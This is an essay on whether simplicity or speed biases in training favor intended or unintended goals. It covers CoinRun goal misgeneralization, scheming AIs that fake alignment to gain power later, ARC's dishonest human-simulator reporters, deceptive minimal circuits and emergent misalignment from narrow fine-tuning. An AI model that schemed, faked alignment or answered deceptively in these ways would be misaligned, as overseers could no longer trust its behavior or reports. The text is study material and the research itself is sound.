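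The share of coins an agent collects is weak evidence of its goal, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that cycled randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. This small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

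The agents might also have learned to head for the wall, rather than to "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that agents could pass through. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it kept going. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies, so it is unclear which goal's length we should measure.

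Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

A two-part code gives a possible explanation. Suppose "go right" is 1,000 bits shorter than "get the coin". If the coin is always at the end, the shorter goal fits every training level. If the coin is placed randomly in 2% of 100,000 levels, an agent that ignores coins would miss roughly 900 of those 2,000. If each miss takes 5 bits to record as an exception, "go right" needs 4,500 extra bits, and "get the coin" gives the shorter code. These bit counts are invented, and the agents were trained to maximize reward rather than minimize code length, but the calculation shows how a small share of levels could change which goal gives the shorter code.

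The maze experiments fit this explanation less well. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size. The agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. An agent can do well in such mazes by heading for the corner and then looking for cheese nearby, but in English that rule is longer than "go to the cheese".

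### Shorter in which language?

English may be the wrong language for comparing the lengths of the two goals. In the game's code, where the coin is a named object with coordinates, "go right" and "get the coin" might each take one line. But the agent receives only pixels, so pursuing the coin requires recognizing it against many backgrounds, while going right requires recognizing only obstacles.

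Another maze experiment suggests that a goal's description length depends on how the network represents it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. "Yellow" and "line" are equally simple words, but a single pixel can show a color, while a shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

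The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this choice of language in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior. He distinguishes two measures of a network's algorithm, its length in a language such as Python and the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. He mostly uses the parameter count, because parameters are a resource that training has to work with.

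The network's existing representations matter even more. If W stands for those representations, the relevant length is the conditional complexity K(goal | W). Suppose a coin detector takes 2,000 bits to describe and a preference for moving right takes 20. For an untrained network, "go right" is far shorter. But a network trained on pictures of games might have a coin detector among its 1,000 features. Picking it out takes only about 10 bits, so "get the coin" could now be the shorter goal.

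Pretraining can therefore change which goal is simplest, and it can also help unintended goals. A language model that has read about exams and job interviews may already represent "what the examiner wants to hear". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection by behavior combined with prior tendencies, and notes that pretraining still strongly influences how language models behave after reinforcement learning. Intended goals may have an advantage if developers make them salient, for example in a written specification that the model learns to imitate. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the behavioral selection model omits an important factor, which is that an AI's motivations may also change when it reflects on them.

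### Goals that training cannot separate

A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the CoinRun problem precise. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals, U and V, if exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both under every distribution used in training. V diverges substantially from U if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for V is very bad for U.

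Suppose a training method may produce any agent that is optimal for U in training. According to the lemma, if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues V in new situations. This is because an agent that pursues V everywhere is also optimal for U in training, so the method may produce it.

The lemma relies mainly on the assumption that training doesn't favor any of these agents over the others. Real training methods have biases, and a bias toward simplicity is one that could favor a particular agent. The lemma gives no probabilities and doesn't predict which goal a system will learn. Moving some of the coins in CoinRun removes the ambiguity between "get the coin" and "go right", but leaves others, such as whether the goal is to get coins or any round yellow object.

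The same paper considers an AI that is trained to answer questions using an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator is always right in training, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would accept" are both optimal. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, only the second goal is optimal. Training would then favor this unintended goal even if honesty had the shorter description.

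### Many ways to split behavior into a planner and a reward

More data can remove the ambiguity in the lemma, but another ambiguity remains even for an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer trying to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They describe the person by a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π.

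Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So without assumptions about the planner, behavior doesn't rule out any reward function.

Simplicity may not rule out such strange planners. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to a CoinRun agent that runs to the right.

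| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds good routes | Higher further right | The agent wants to go right and is good at it |
| Outputs π for any reward function | Zero everywhere | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | The agent always does what it least wants |
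| Finds the worst routes | Higher further left | The agent wants to go left and is extremely bad at it |

The first row is the sensible interpretation. The next three are degenerate, because all the information about behavior is in either the planner or the reward function. But they are also among the shortest. Given any pair that explains π, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function to get π, then build each degenerate pair from π. If D is a degenerate pair, then

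K(D) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the conversion program. If the sensible pair takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, a degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits. The last row is about as short as the first, since converting one into the other only requires changing two signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for humans the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people from different cultures disagree about. Even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. These choices may add many bits that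 π doesn't contain.

The results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the conversions between pairs are short, as they are in most ordinary languages. They also argue that penalizing running time doesn't solve the problem.

All five interpretations give the same policy, so the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting behavior. An observer who has seen only some levels may predict the others well with a short rule such as "it finds routes to the right". The choice of interpretation matters when the planner changes. If further training made the planner perfect without changing the reward function, an agent described by the first row would run right more efficiently, while one described by the last row would turn around and run left. The shortest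 description of the agent's current behavior isn't enough to predict which would happen.

Description length can become useful again if we make assumptions about the planner. Langosco and colleagues assumed that agents in a 20 × 20 grid head for a particular cell and occasionally move at random. They compared this agent model with a model of a "device" that reacts only to the type of cell in front of it. For paths that led to the goal's old location, the agent model gave a much shorter code than the device model (14.1 compared with 30). For a policy that had only memorized a route from one starting point, the device model's code was slightly shorter (69 compared with 72). The method could identify goals because they had excluded the degenerate planners in advance.

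Looking inside the system can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, and have judged from his confident manner that he will win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. We could tell from Alice's algorithm which is right if we knew what its variables stood for. A network's weights likewise contain information that its behavior doesn't.

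### The case that short descriptions favor unintended goals

A general method of pursuing goals can have a short description: consider the possible actions, predict their results and choose the best. Human values seem to need a much longer one, because people care about many things and make exceptions and compromises. Armstrong and Mindermann list Marvin Minsky, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who have argued that human values are complex. If so, a training method that favors short descriptions might produce a system that combines a capable planner with a goal simpler than human values.

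*Scheming AIs* considers a particularly dangerous version of this. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas an AI that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. According to the counting argument, training is therefore more likely to produce a schemer. A related simplicity argument is that, since almost any goal will do, training can give a schemer one of the goals with the shortest descriptions.

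Carlsmith considers the counting argument a serious source of concern, but he thinks the advantage a schemer gets from simplicity is probably very small. Suppose 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer wouldn't save even that much, because it also has to understand honesty to do well in training. It might save only some of the parameters needed to point to a concept that the model already has.

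If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50-bit labels are enough to tell them apart, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits for an average concept. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

However, saving a small share of the model's capacity could give a goal a large advantage. If each goal's probability were proportional to 2^(−K), a goal 50 bits shorter than another would be about 10¹⁵ times more probable. Training data that distinguished the two goals could overcome this advantage, but there may be no such data, because a schemer behaves well throughout training. The size of the saving therefore matters less than how strongly training favors short goals.

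Carlsmith doubts that the preference is this strong. If training always produced the shortest goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might learn to maximize hydrogen because hydrogen was the easiest concept to point to. He finds goals related to training more plausible, and the intended goal is one of those. The CoinRun agents' mistakes fit this view, since going right was closely tied to the reward, although those agents were far too simple to scheme. A schemer may also need extra parameters to work out when to cooperate, which could cancel out the parameters saved by a shorter goal.

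### Counting functions or counting programs

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions fit the training data perfectly. Almost none of them gets even half of the other problems right, yet the trained network generalized.

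Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinary network with 98.5% test accuracy. Training evidently doesn't select at random among functions that fit the data, so Belrose and Pope see no reason to assume that it selects at random among goals.

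In the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, Evan Hubinger, who had made one of the best-known counting arguments, replies that the count should cover programs rather than functions. Many programs compute a straight line, for example, because anyone can add useless instructions to the shortest one. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* gives a formula that counts all the programs p for a function f:

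−log₂ Σₚ 2^(−|p|).

By this measure, 256 programs of equal length together count as much as one program that is 8 bits shorter. The result is within a constant of K(f), so counting programs this way is nearly the same as preferring short ones.

Counting bits this way correctly favors addition. A rule unrelated to addition would need about 14,200 bits to match the 992 training answers, while a program that adds might need a few hundred. Belrose and Pope also offer a parody of the simplicity argument, in which a network gives correct answers in training and one constant answer everywhere else. But that network would have to recognize the training problems, and listing them takes about 18,000 bits if they are a random sample.

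Behaving differently after training adds much less description length if a short rule separates training from later use. In CoinRun, "the coin is at the right end" is true of every training level. A program that collects the coin in those levels and does something else in all others may need only a few extra bits. The same could be true of an AI that can tell when it is in training. Success on randomly held-out problems is therefore weak evidence about goals in new kinds of situations. However, Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance even when the test data look fairly different.

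CoinRun also gives some reason for optimism. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that agents could have learned countless strange rules that fit the few levels with randomly placed coins. The agents learned to collect coins instead, which suggests that the intended goal was simpler than those alternatives. But Langosco and colleagues knew which proxy they had to rule out, and designers of more complex systems may not know this.

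Belrose and Pope go further and question whether networks have goals that are separate from their behavior. In their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and a goal is a convenient summary of them. If they are right, training can't favor the shortest goal, because the network has no separate goal. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less. One reply in the discussion is that people are also made of simpler parts, yet some people pursue hidden goals.

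*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint. The share of possible goals that are safe likewise depends on how we choose among them. A commenter objects that safe goals would be rare in almost any space unless someone built in very specific information. The author responds that most DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce no legs, but evolution can still make legs common. Training on human writing also builds in very specific information. The disagreement is about how much shorter this training makes the description of the intended goal than the descriptions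 of its rivals, which nobody has measured.

A preference for simple, general methods might instead have no consistent effect on values. A more general system may find more ways to exploit a flawed reward, but a less general one may memorize good behavior and fail in unfamiliar situations. Simplicity could still favor a particular goal in a particular case, as it may have done in CoinRun, so any useful prediction would have to consider the network and its training data.

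### What sophistication would add

Both CoinRun goals have short descriptions, so both have little sophistication. Sophistication also doesn't help choose among Armstrong and Mindermann's interpretations. Short programs that always halt can convert a finite policy into a degenerate planner-reward pair and back, and such conversions hardly change sophistication. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function hardly changes it either.

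Leaving out the incidental detail could be harmful when a system is learning human values. Suppose a short theory explains what kinds of values a social animal could evolve, and a long index picks out the ones people actually have. Human values would then have high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication. An AI that learned only the theory would not know which of the possible values people hold.

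In a large enough collection of text, even a detailed description of a human value could save enough bits to count toward epiplexity. But the network would also learn about greed, revenge and the ambitions of fictional villains from the same text. If it represents all of these, specifying which one it pursues may take only a few dozen bits, and those bits have almost no structure to measure.

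## Can computing time tell intended goals from unintended ones?

Two goals can have descriptions of about the same length but take very different amounts of computation to pursue. A training method that penalized computing time might choose between them when a preference for short descriptions could not. Its choice would depend on how many steps of computation it treated as equal to one bit of description.

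### Trading length for time

Leonid Levin proposed a cost that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. If program p takes t(p, x) steps to print x, then

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) : p outputs x }.

Logical depth depends only on programs that are nearly as short as possible, but Levin's measure can favor a longer program if it is fast enough. Suppose one program for x has 1,000 bits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, and another has 1,200 bits and takes 2²⁰ steps. Their scores are 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 and 1,200 + 20 = 1,220, so the short, slow program has the lower score. If each step counted as much as one bit, the short program would score about a trillion and the long one about a million, so the long, fast program would have the lower score.

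The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. In phase i of Levin's search, every program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the time. There are 2^|p| programs of length |p|, so each length gets 2ⁱ steps in total. The search finds a program once i reaches the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Levin's measure therefore covers the time to find a program as well as the time to run it, whereas epiplexity limits only the running time. For the 1,000-bit program above, the search would take about 2¹⁰⁵¹ steps.

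The logarithm also means that running time adds very little to Levin's measure. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 2¹¹⁸ steps, which would add less than 120 bits.

Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea into a method of prediction in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). He postulated that the strings no program can print within t steps should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. His speed prior, like Solomonoff's predictor, adds up the weights of all programs that could be printing the data, but it gives slow programs less weight. In *The New AI*, he presents the speed prior as an alternative to Solomonoff's uncomputable measure.

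*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) compares Schmidhuber's prior with a variant based directly on Levin complexity. The table applies the formulas to the two programs above, ignoring constant factors.

| Predictor | Weight of program p | 1,000 bits, 2⁴⁰ steps | 1,200 bits, 2²⁰ steps | Advantage of the short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 2^(−\|p\|) | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ | 2²⁰⁰ |
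| Levin-cost variant | 2^(−\|p\|) / t | 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹²²⁰ | 2¹⁸⁰ |
| Schmidhuber's | 2^(−2\|p\|) / t | 2⁻²⁰⁴⁰ | 2⁻²⁴²⁰ | 2³⁸⁰ |

Despite its name, Schmidhuber's speed prior favors the short, slow program more strongly than Solomonoff's predictor does, because it counts length twice.

Filan and colleagues proved that the Levin-cost variant predicts well whenever a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the probabilities of the source. Over the first n predictions, its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most

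2D + 2√(LD),

where L is the informed predictor's loss and D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. If the source has no randomness, L is zero and the number of errors grows at most logarithmically. For example, if a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps, the total error is at most 1,000 ln 2 + 2 ln n. After a million bits this limit is about 721, compared with 693 for Solomonoff's predictor.

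Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for sequences without randomness. For random sources, Filan and colleagues left the question open but suspected the guarantee fails. A program that outputs a record of n coin tosses is about n bits long, so counting length twice adds another n bits to the penalty.

Both priors are computable, but not efficiently. Filan and colleagues give algorithms that take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior. If such an algorithm existed, a fast program could use it to print a sequence, always choosing the bit with the lower predicted probability. A predictor based on the approximation would then be wrong every time, which contradicts the logarithmic limit on errors.

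These theorems concern the continuation of a single sequence. Like Solomonoff's bound, they limit the total error but not when the errors happen.

### Honest answers and predicted beliefs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, studied whether penalties on complexity or computing time could make an AI answer honestly. Its 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One network, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

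Two different reporters could do equally well in training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers if a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. ARC considered several penalties that might penalize the human simulator more than the translator and, for each one, looked for a case where it would fail. The results are thought experiments, without proofs or tests on networks.

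A penalty on description length seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits and the translator takes 1 million. The simulator's length depends only on people, but the translator's may grow with the predictor. If a larger predictor tracks atoms instead of solid objects, the translator might take 100 million bits, and the penalty would then favor the simulator.

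A penalty on computing time has the same problem, since a translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to read many of them. But with this penalty, the translator might have an advantage that grows with the predictor. Perfect inference about the world is infeasible, so a human simulator can keep improving its answers by computing more, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. The approach fails if the training questions are too easy for this difference to matter. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because it's possible that neither reporter could answer questions about an encrypted message. ARC still found this approach more promising, since a clever choice of questions might give the translator a large enough advantage.

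Another proposal counts all the computation behind the parts of the predictor's state that the reporter reads as part of the reporter's computing time. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the human simulator has to wait for the whole video. But a robber might first tamper with the camera so well that nobody could notice, and then steal the diamond only if the tampering works. When the tampering happens, the predictor's state may already determine what people will believe but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is can then finish before an honest one and give the wrong answer.

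ARC also considered penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the human simulator needs only the predicted video. However, a dishonest reporter can check which predictor it is reading and answer nonsensically if it isn't the expected one. This check adds little to the reporter's length if the predictor has a short description. A simulation of atoms may have a short description despite its huge number of variables, because the same few laws govern every atom. A predictor that is short to describe but slow to run could therefore defeat the penalties on length, time and flexibility together.

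The remaining proposal compares answers across many inputs. If two scenes are nearly identical and only one shows obvious tampering, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks suspicious. To avoid this, a dishonest reporter might have to consider so many other scenes that honesty would take less computation. ARC counters that the difficulty of looking consistent to people depends mostly on people, so with a large enough predictor, looking consistent could still take less computation than translation. ARC calls this argument "very far from watertight". *ELK prize results* describes a dishonest reporter that needs little computation. It uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the video, then answers as if that world were real.

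Paul Christiano, one of the report's authors, put the chance that some training method works even in the worst case at about 50%.

### The computing cost of a hidden goal

A schemer has to do extra reasoning that an AI with the intended goal doesn't need. Hubinger makes this argument in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, using the example of a model whose long-term goal is to collect gold coins. To do well in training, the model has to infer that cooperating now will lead to more coins later. Hubinger thinks this adds computing time without making the model's description longer, because the model makes the inference while it runs. A program with a hidden goal may therefore be shorter but slower than one with the intended goal. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022) suggests that favoring fast programs in training could help prevent deception for this reason.

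Carlsmith compares the two effects using rough estimates. He supposes that a network with 1,000 layers performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that deciding to cooperate takes at least ten, so the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. A simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. The disadvantage would be larger if the schemer also had to keep checking whether it could safely escape, and smaller if it could store its decision instead of repeating the reasoning. Carlsmith thinks other factors, such as how early training stops, could easily outweigh both effects.

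The comparison also depends on how heavily time is weighted against length. Running 0.1% longer adds log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, to Levin's measure. A schemer whose goal is 50 bits shorter would still have the lower total unless it ran about 2⁵⁰ times as long. A penalty of one bit per arithmetic operation would reverse this, because a trillion-parameter network performs trillions of operations per input, so running 0.1% longer would add billions of bits. Carlsmith's percentages don't establish which of these penalties, if either, ordinary training resembles.

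Hubinger doubts that developers could impose a strong speed penalty without hurting performance too much. He cites an experiment with translation networks of different sizes, in which those just large enough to fit the training data had the highest loss on new data. He infers that short descriptions model real-world data better than fast computations do. But a smaller network has fewer weights and also does less computation, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) disagrees with him about how heavily training disfavors speed, and argues that a preference for both speed and simplicity would probably work against deception.

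The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it limits maximum or average computation. A network's size limits its computation on every input, but doesn't discourage it from using the full amount. Penalizing average computation, for example by rewarding shorter written reasoning, would discourage unnecessary steps on easy inputs. Hubinger expects that deception could survive on hard inputs, where the model has to reason at length anyway.

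In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger proves under two assumptions that the smallest circuit (a fixed arrangement of logic gates) that performs a task well enough can be deceptive. He assumes that for some varied set of tasks, the smallest such circuit works by learning a policy for the current task and then running it. He also assumes that the learned policy is deceptive on one of these tasks. The proof combines all the tasks into one larger task that begins by selecting one of them at random. The same circuit is the smallest for this larger task, and it behaves deceptively when the task with the deceptive policy is selected. The assumptions are compatible because the fastest way to find a policy may produce one that isn't the fastest to run.

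Most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions. One commenter notes that the proof would work just as well if deception were replaced with any other property. Another asks why the smallest circuit would learn a policy at all, since building in the finished policy would avoid the search. Hubinger replies that with enough different tasks, a table of solutions needs a larger circuit than a method of learning does. The second commenter agrees about tables but still expects good built-in rules to beat a general search. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* supports Hubinger's view, arguing that when tasks vary enough, speed and simplicity both favor systems that learn.

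A speed penalty can also favor the wrong goal in systems too simple to scheme. A CoinRun agent that just goes right doesn't have to recognize a coin, so "go right" probably takes fewer bits to describe and less computation to pursue than "get the coin." A speed penalty helps only when the unintended goal takes more computation than the intended one.

### Are human values deep?

Human values may also take a long time to compute in another sense, because evolution and culture produced them over a very long history. Apart from chance events, that history may follow from short laws and simple starting conditions, but no learner could rerun it. A learner would have to store information about the results instead, like the networks that couldn't apply rule 54 enough times. That information could take far more bits than the laws that produced the results.

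Levin's measure doesn't capture this difficulty. Even if rerunning the history took 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, the running time would add only 400 bits. A fixed limit on computing time, like the one in epiplexity, rules out the rerun altogether.

If human values are deep, Bennett's slow-growth law implies that a fast process like training could hardly produce them from shallow data. Training would have to copy them from data that already contain the results of the long history that formed them, such as human writing. The law is proven, but the depth of human values is a conjecture, and testing it would require encoding them as a string. Depth also wouldn't separate the values that designers intend from other human motives. Revenge and greed have the same long history as kindness, so they may be just as deep.

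Sebastian Benthall suggested using depth as the objective itself. In the forum post *Proposal*, he imagines a machine that can optimize anything and looks for an objective that would stop it from ending human history. Let D(u) be the logical depth of a future state of the universe u, and let D(u/h) be its depth for someone who already has a record h of humanity. His first version maximized the ratio D(u/h)/D(u), but during the discussion he decided that this formula was wrong. In *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, he replaced it with

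g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

which is the computing time that the record of humanity saves.

Suppose one future builds on human history and takes 1,000 units of time to compute from scratch but 100 with the record of that history. Another future is full of machines solving logic puzzles and takes 1,000 units either way. The original formula gives a ratio of 0.1 for the first future and 1 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. The revised formula gives 900 and 0, so it ranks the first higher, as Benthall wanted.

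Under the revised formula, the machine could get nearly the highest score by keeping an archive of humanity and no people. Benthall offers the rough inequality D(u/h) > D(u) − D(h), which implies that no future can score much more than D(h), the depth of the record. A universe containing only a copy of the record would score about that much, because the copy takes D(h) steps to compute from scratch and very few when the record is supplied.

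Commenters on the first post objected that the machine could put the depth in details that nobody values. It could make a brain's neurons fire in patterns that encode the running times of programs, use people as parts of a giant computer, or hide the results of deep computations in slight changes to cultural artifacts. One commenter worried that people might create the most depth when pain makes them think frantically, which would give the machine a reason to torture them. The same commenter saw no reason why the objective would correctly rank even two futures that differ only in whether someone stubs a toe. Benthall answered that he was trying to preserve human existence, which he considered a separate problem from creating a utopia. He agreed that the idea needs a toy model and a proof. Logical depth is also uncomputable, so the machine could only approximate its objective.

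In the discussion of the second post, Benthall suggests that choices are among the most computationally complex things people do, so an objective based on depth might protect human freedom. He acknowledges that he hasn't argued for this. A reader suggests that the most ethical outcome might instead be simple or shallow, in which case a machine that maximizes depth would miss it.

In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal give intrinsic value to all organized complexity, including that outside human history, and measure it by logical depth. They propose that people should preserve, increase and promote it. But ranking by depth alone would put a long list of which programs halt above almost anything people have made.

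## Which learned goals and values carry over in experiments?

Arguments about description length and computing time suggest which goal a training method might prefer, but only experiments can show which goal a network learns. Researchers have trained language models and small maze agents on data that fit several goals, then tested them in new situations. None of these experiments measured the description length, sophistication, logical depth or epiplexity of what the networks learned, though some measured related quantities. For most of the experiments, we can work out roughly what a complexity measure would have predicted.

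### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model (training it further) on computer code with security flaws changed its answers to unrelated questions. Even a remark like "I am bored" could get a harmful reply. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports has the same effect.

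A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by giving harmful answers only about medicine or by giving harmful answers about everything.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared the general and narrow policies in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general policy. They got the narrow one by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on questions about other topics. The network can therefore represent the narrow policy, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

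Soligo and colleagues then compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. A solution is efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the weights, measured by the norm of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A solution is stable if random noise in the weights raises its loss only a little. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite this as evidence that the general solution is much easier to reach.

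Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying the learning rate schedule across runs. If a run had found a narrow solution, it should have been better aligned than another run with the same or higher training loss. They found no meaningful differences of this kind, and the largest gap shrank as they added test questions.

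### Is a small change a short description?

The norm of a weight change does correspond to a description length under one particular code. Suppose a sender and receiver both have the original model. The sender transmits each weight change to a fixed precision, using a code designed for changes that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A change with norm r then takes

r² / (2σ² ln 2) + c bits,

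where c depends on the precision and the number of weights. If r is 10σ, the first term is about 72 bits. If r is 20σ, it is about 289 bits.

Stability affects c because a solution that tolerates twice as much noise in every weight needs one fewer bit per weight. Efficiency and stability therefore both favor solutions with short codes, much as the local learning coefficient does.

But this code can be far from the shortest. Increasing every weight by 10% is a large change with a very short description, while a tiny random change to every weight has a small norm but a long description. In some networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the norm without changing the network's behavior. Musat's theorem relates norm to Kolmogorov complexity only for the smallest network that computes a function, and a fine-tuned language model is far from the smallest.

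A rough estimate of description length still predicts the result. If the original model already represents 10,000 concepts, specifying "medicine" takes about 13 bits. The narrow policy needs those bits, but they don't improve its training performance because every training question is about medicine. The KL penalty changes this by adding questions on which the general policy does badly. Sophistication wouldn't help predict the result, since both policies would score near zero. Depth would hardly help either, since checking whether a question is about medicine takes very little computation.

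An advantage of 13 bits is small, though. If the narrow policy predicted each of 5,000 training answers better by 0.01 bits, it would save 50 bits and have the shorter total code. The result may therefore depend more on how well the condition works than on its length.

A narrow policy has to recognize medical questions and will sometimes miss one. Suppose it misses 1% of the training questions, perhaps ones about sleep or diet, and gives good advice instead. If each miss adds 100 bits to the code length of the harmful answer, the average code length rises by 1 bit per answer. The general policy avoids this increase because it doesn't depend on whether a question is medical.

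These misfires could explain both of Soligo and colleagues' measurements. Recognizing the topic more reliably may take larger weights, which would make the narrow solution less efficient. Noise in the weights would blur the distinction again, making the solution less stable. In a two-part code, misfires lengthen the description of the data, not of the model. Finding which training questions account for the narrow model's extra loss would help test this explanation. If they are mostly borderline medical questions, misfires are probably responsible.

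### What kind of policy do the models learn?

If the general policy is easy to learn because the model already represents something like a harmful character, then blocking that representation should prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by removing a small set of directions from the model's activations (its internal signals) throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to the original model's activations made it misaligned without fine-tuning.

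The directions overlapped with a direction associated with the model's role as an assistant, so removing them might have disrupted its normal behavior. But when the experimenters excluded the overlap, the rate was still zero and the answers were more coherent. This supports the idea that fine-tuning only has to point to something the model already has, which takes few bits.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that models acquire a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for the fine-tuning questions and for 822 user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. After fine-tuning, prompts whose activations had been closer to the average for the training questions tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model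 and dataset.

Distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than that figure suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the scatter, and they reported the correlation from the network layer where it was highest. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation.

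On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for fine-tuned models but −0.08 for models that were only told to be evil. Individual models in the second group varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69.

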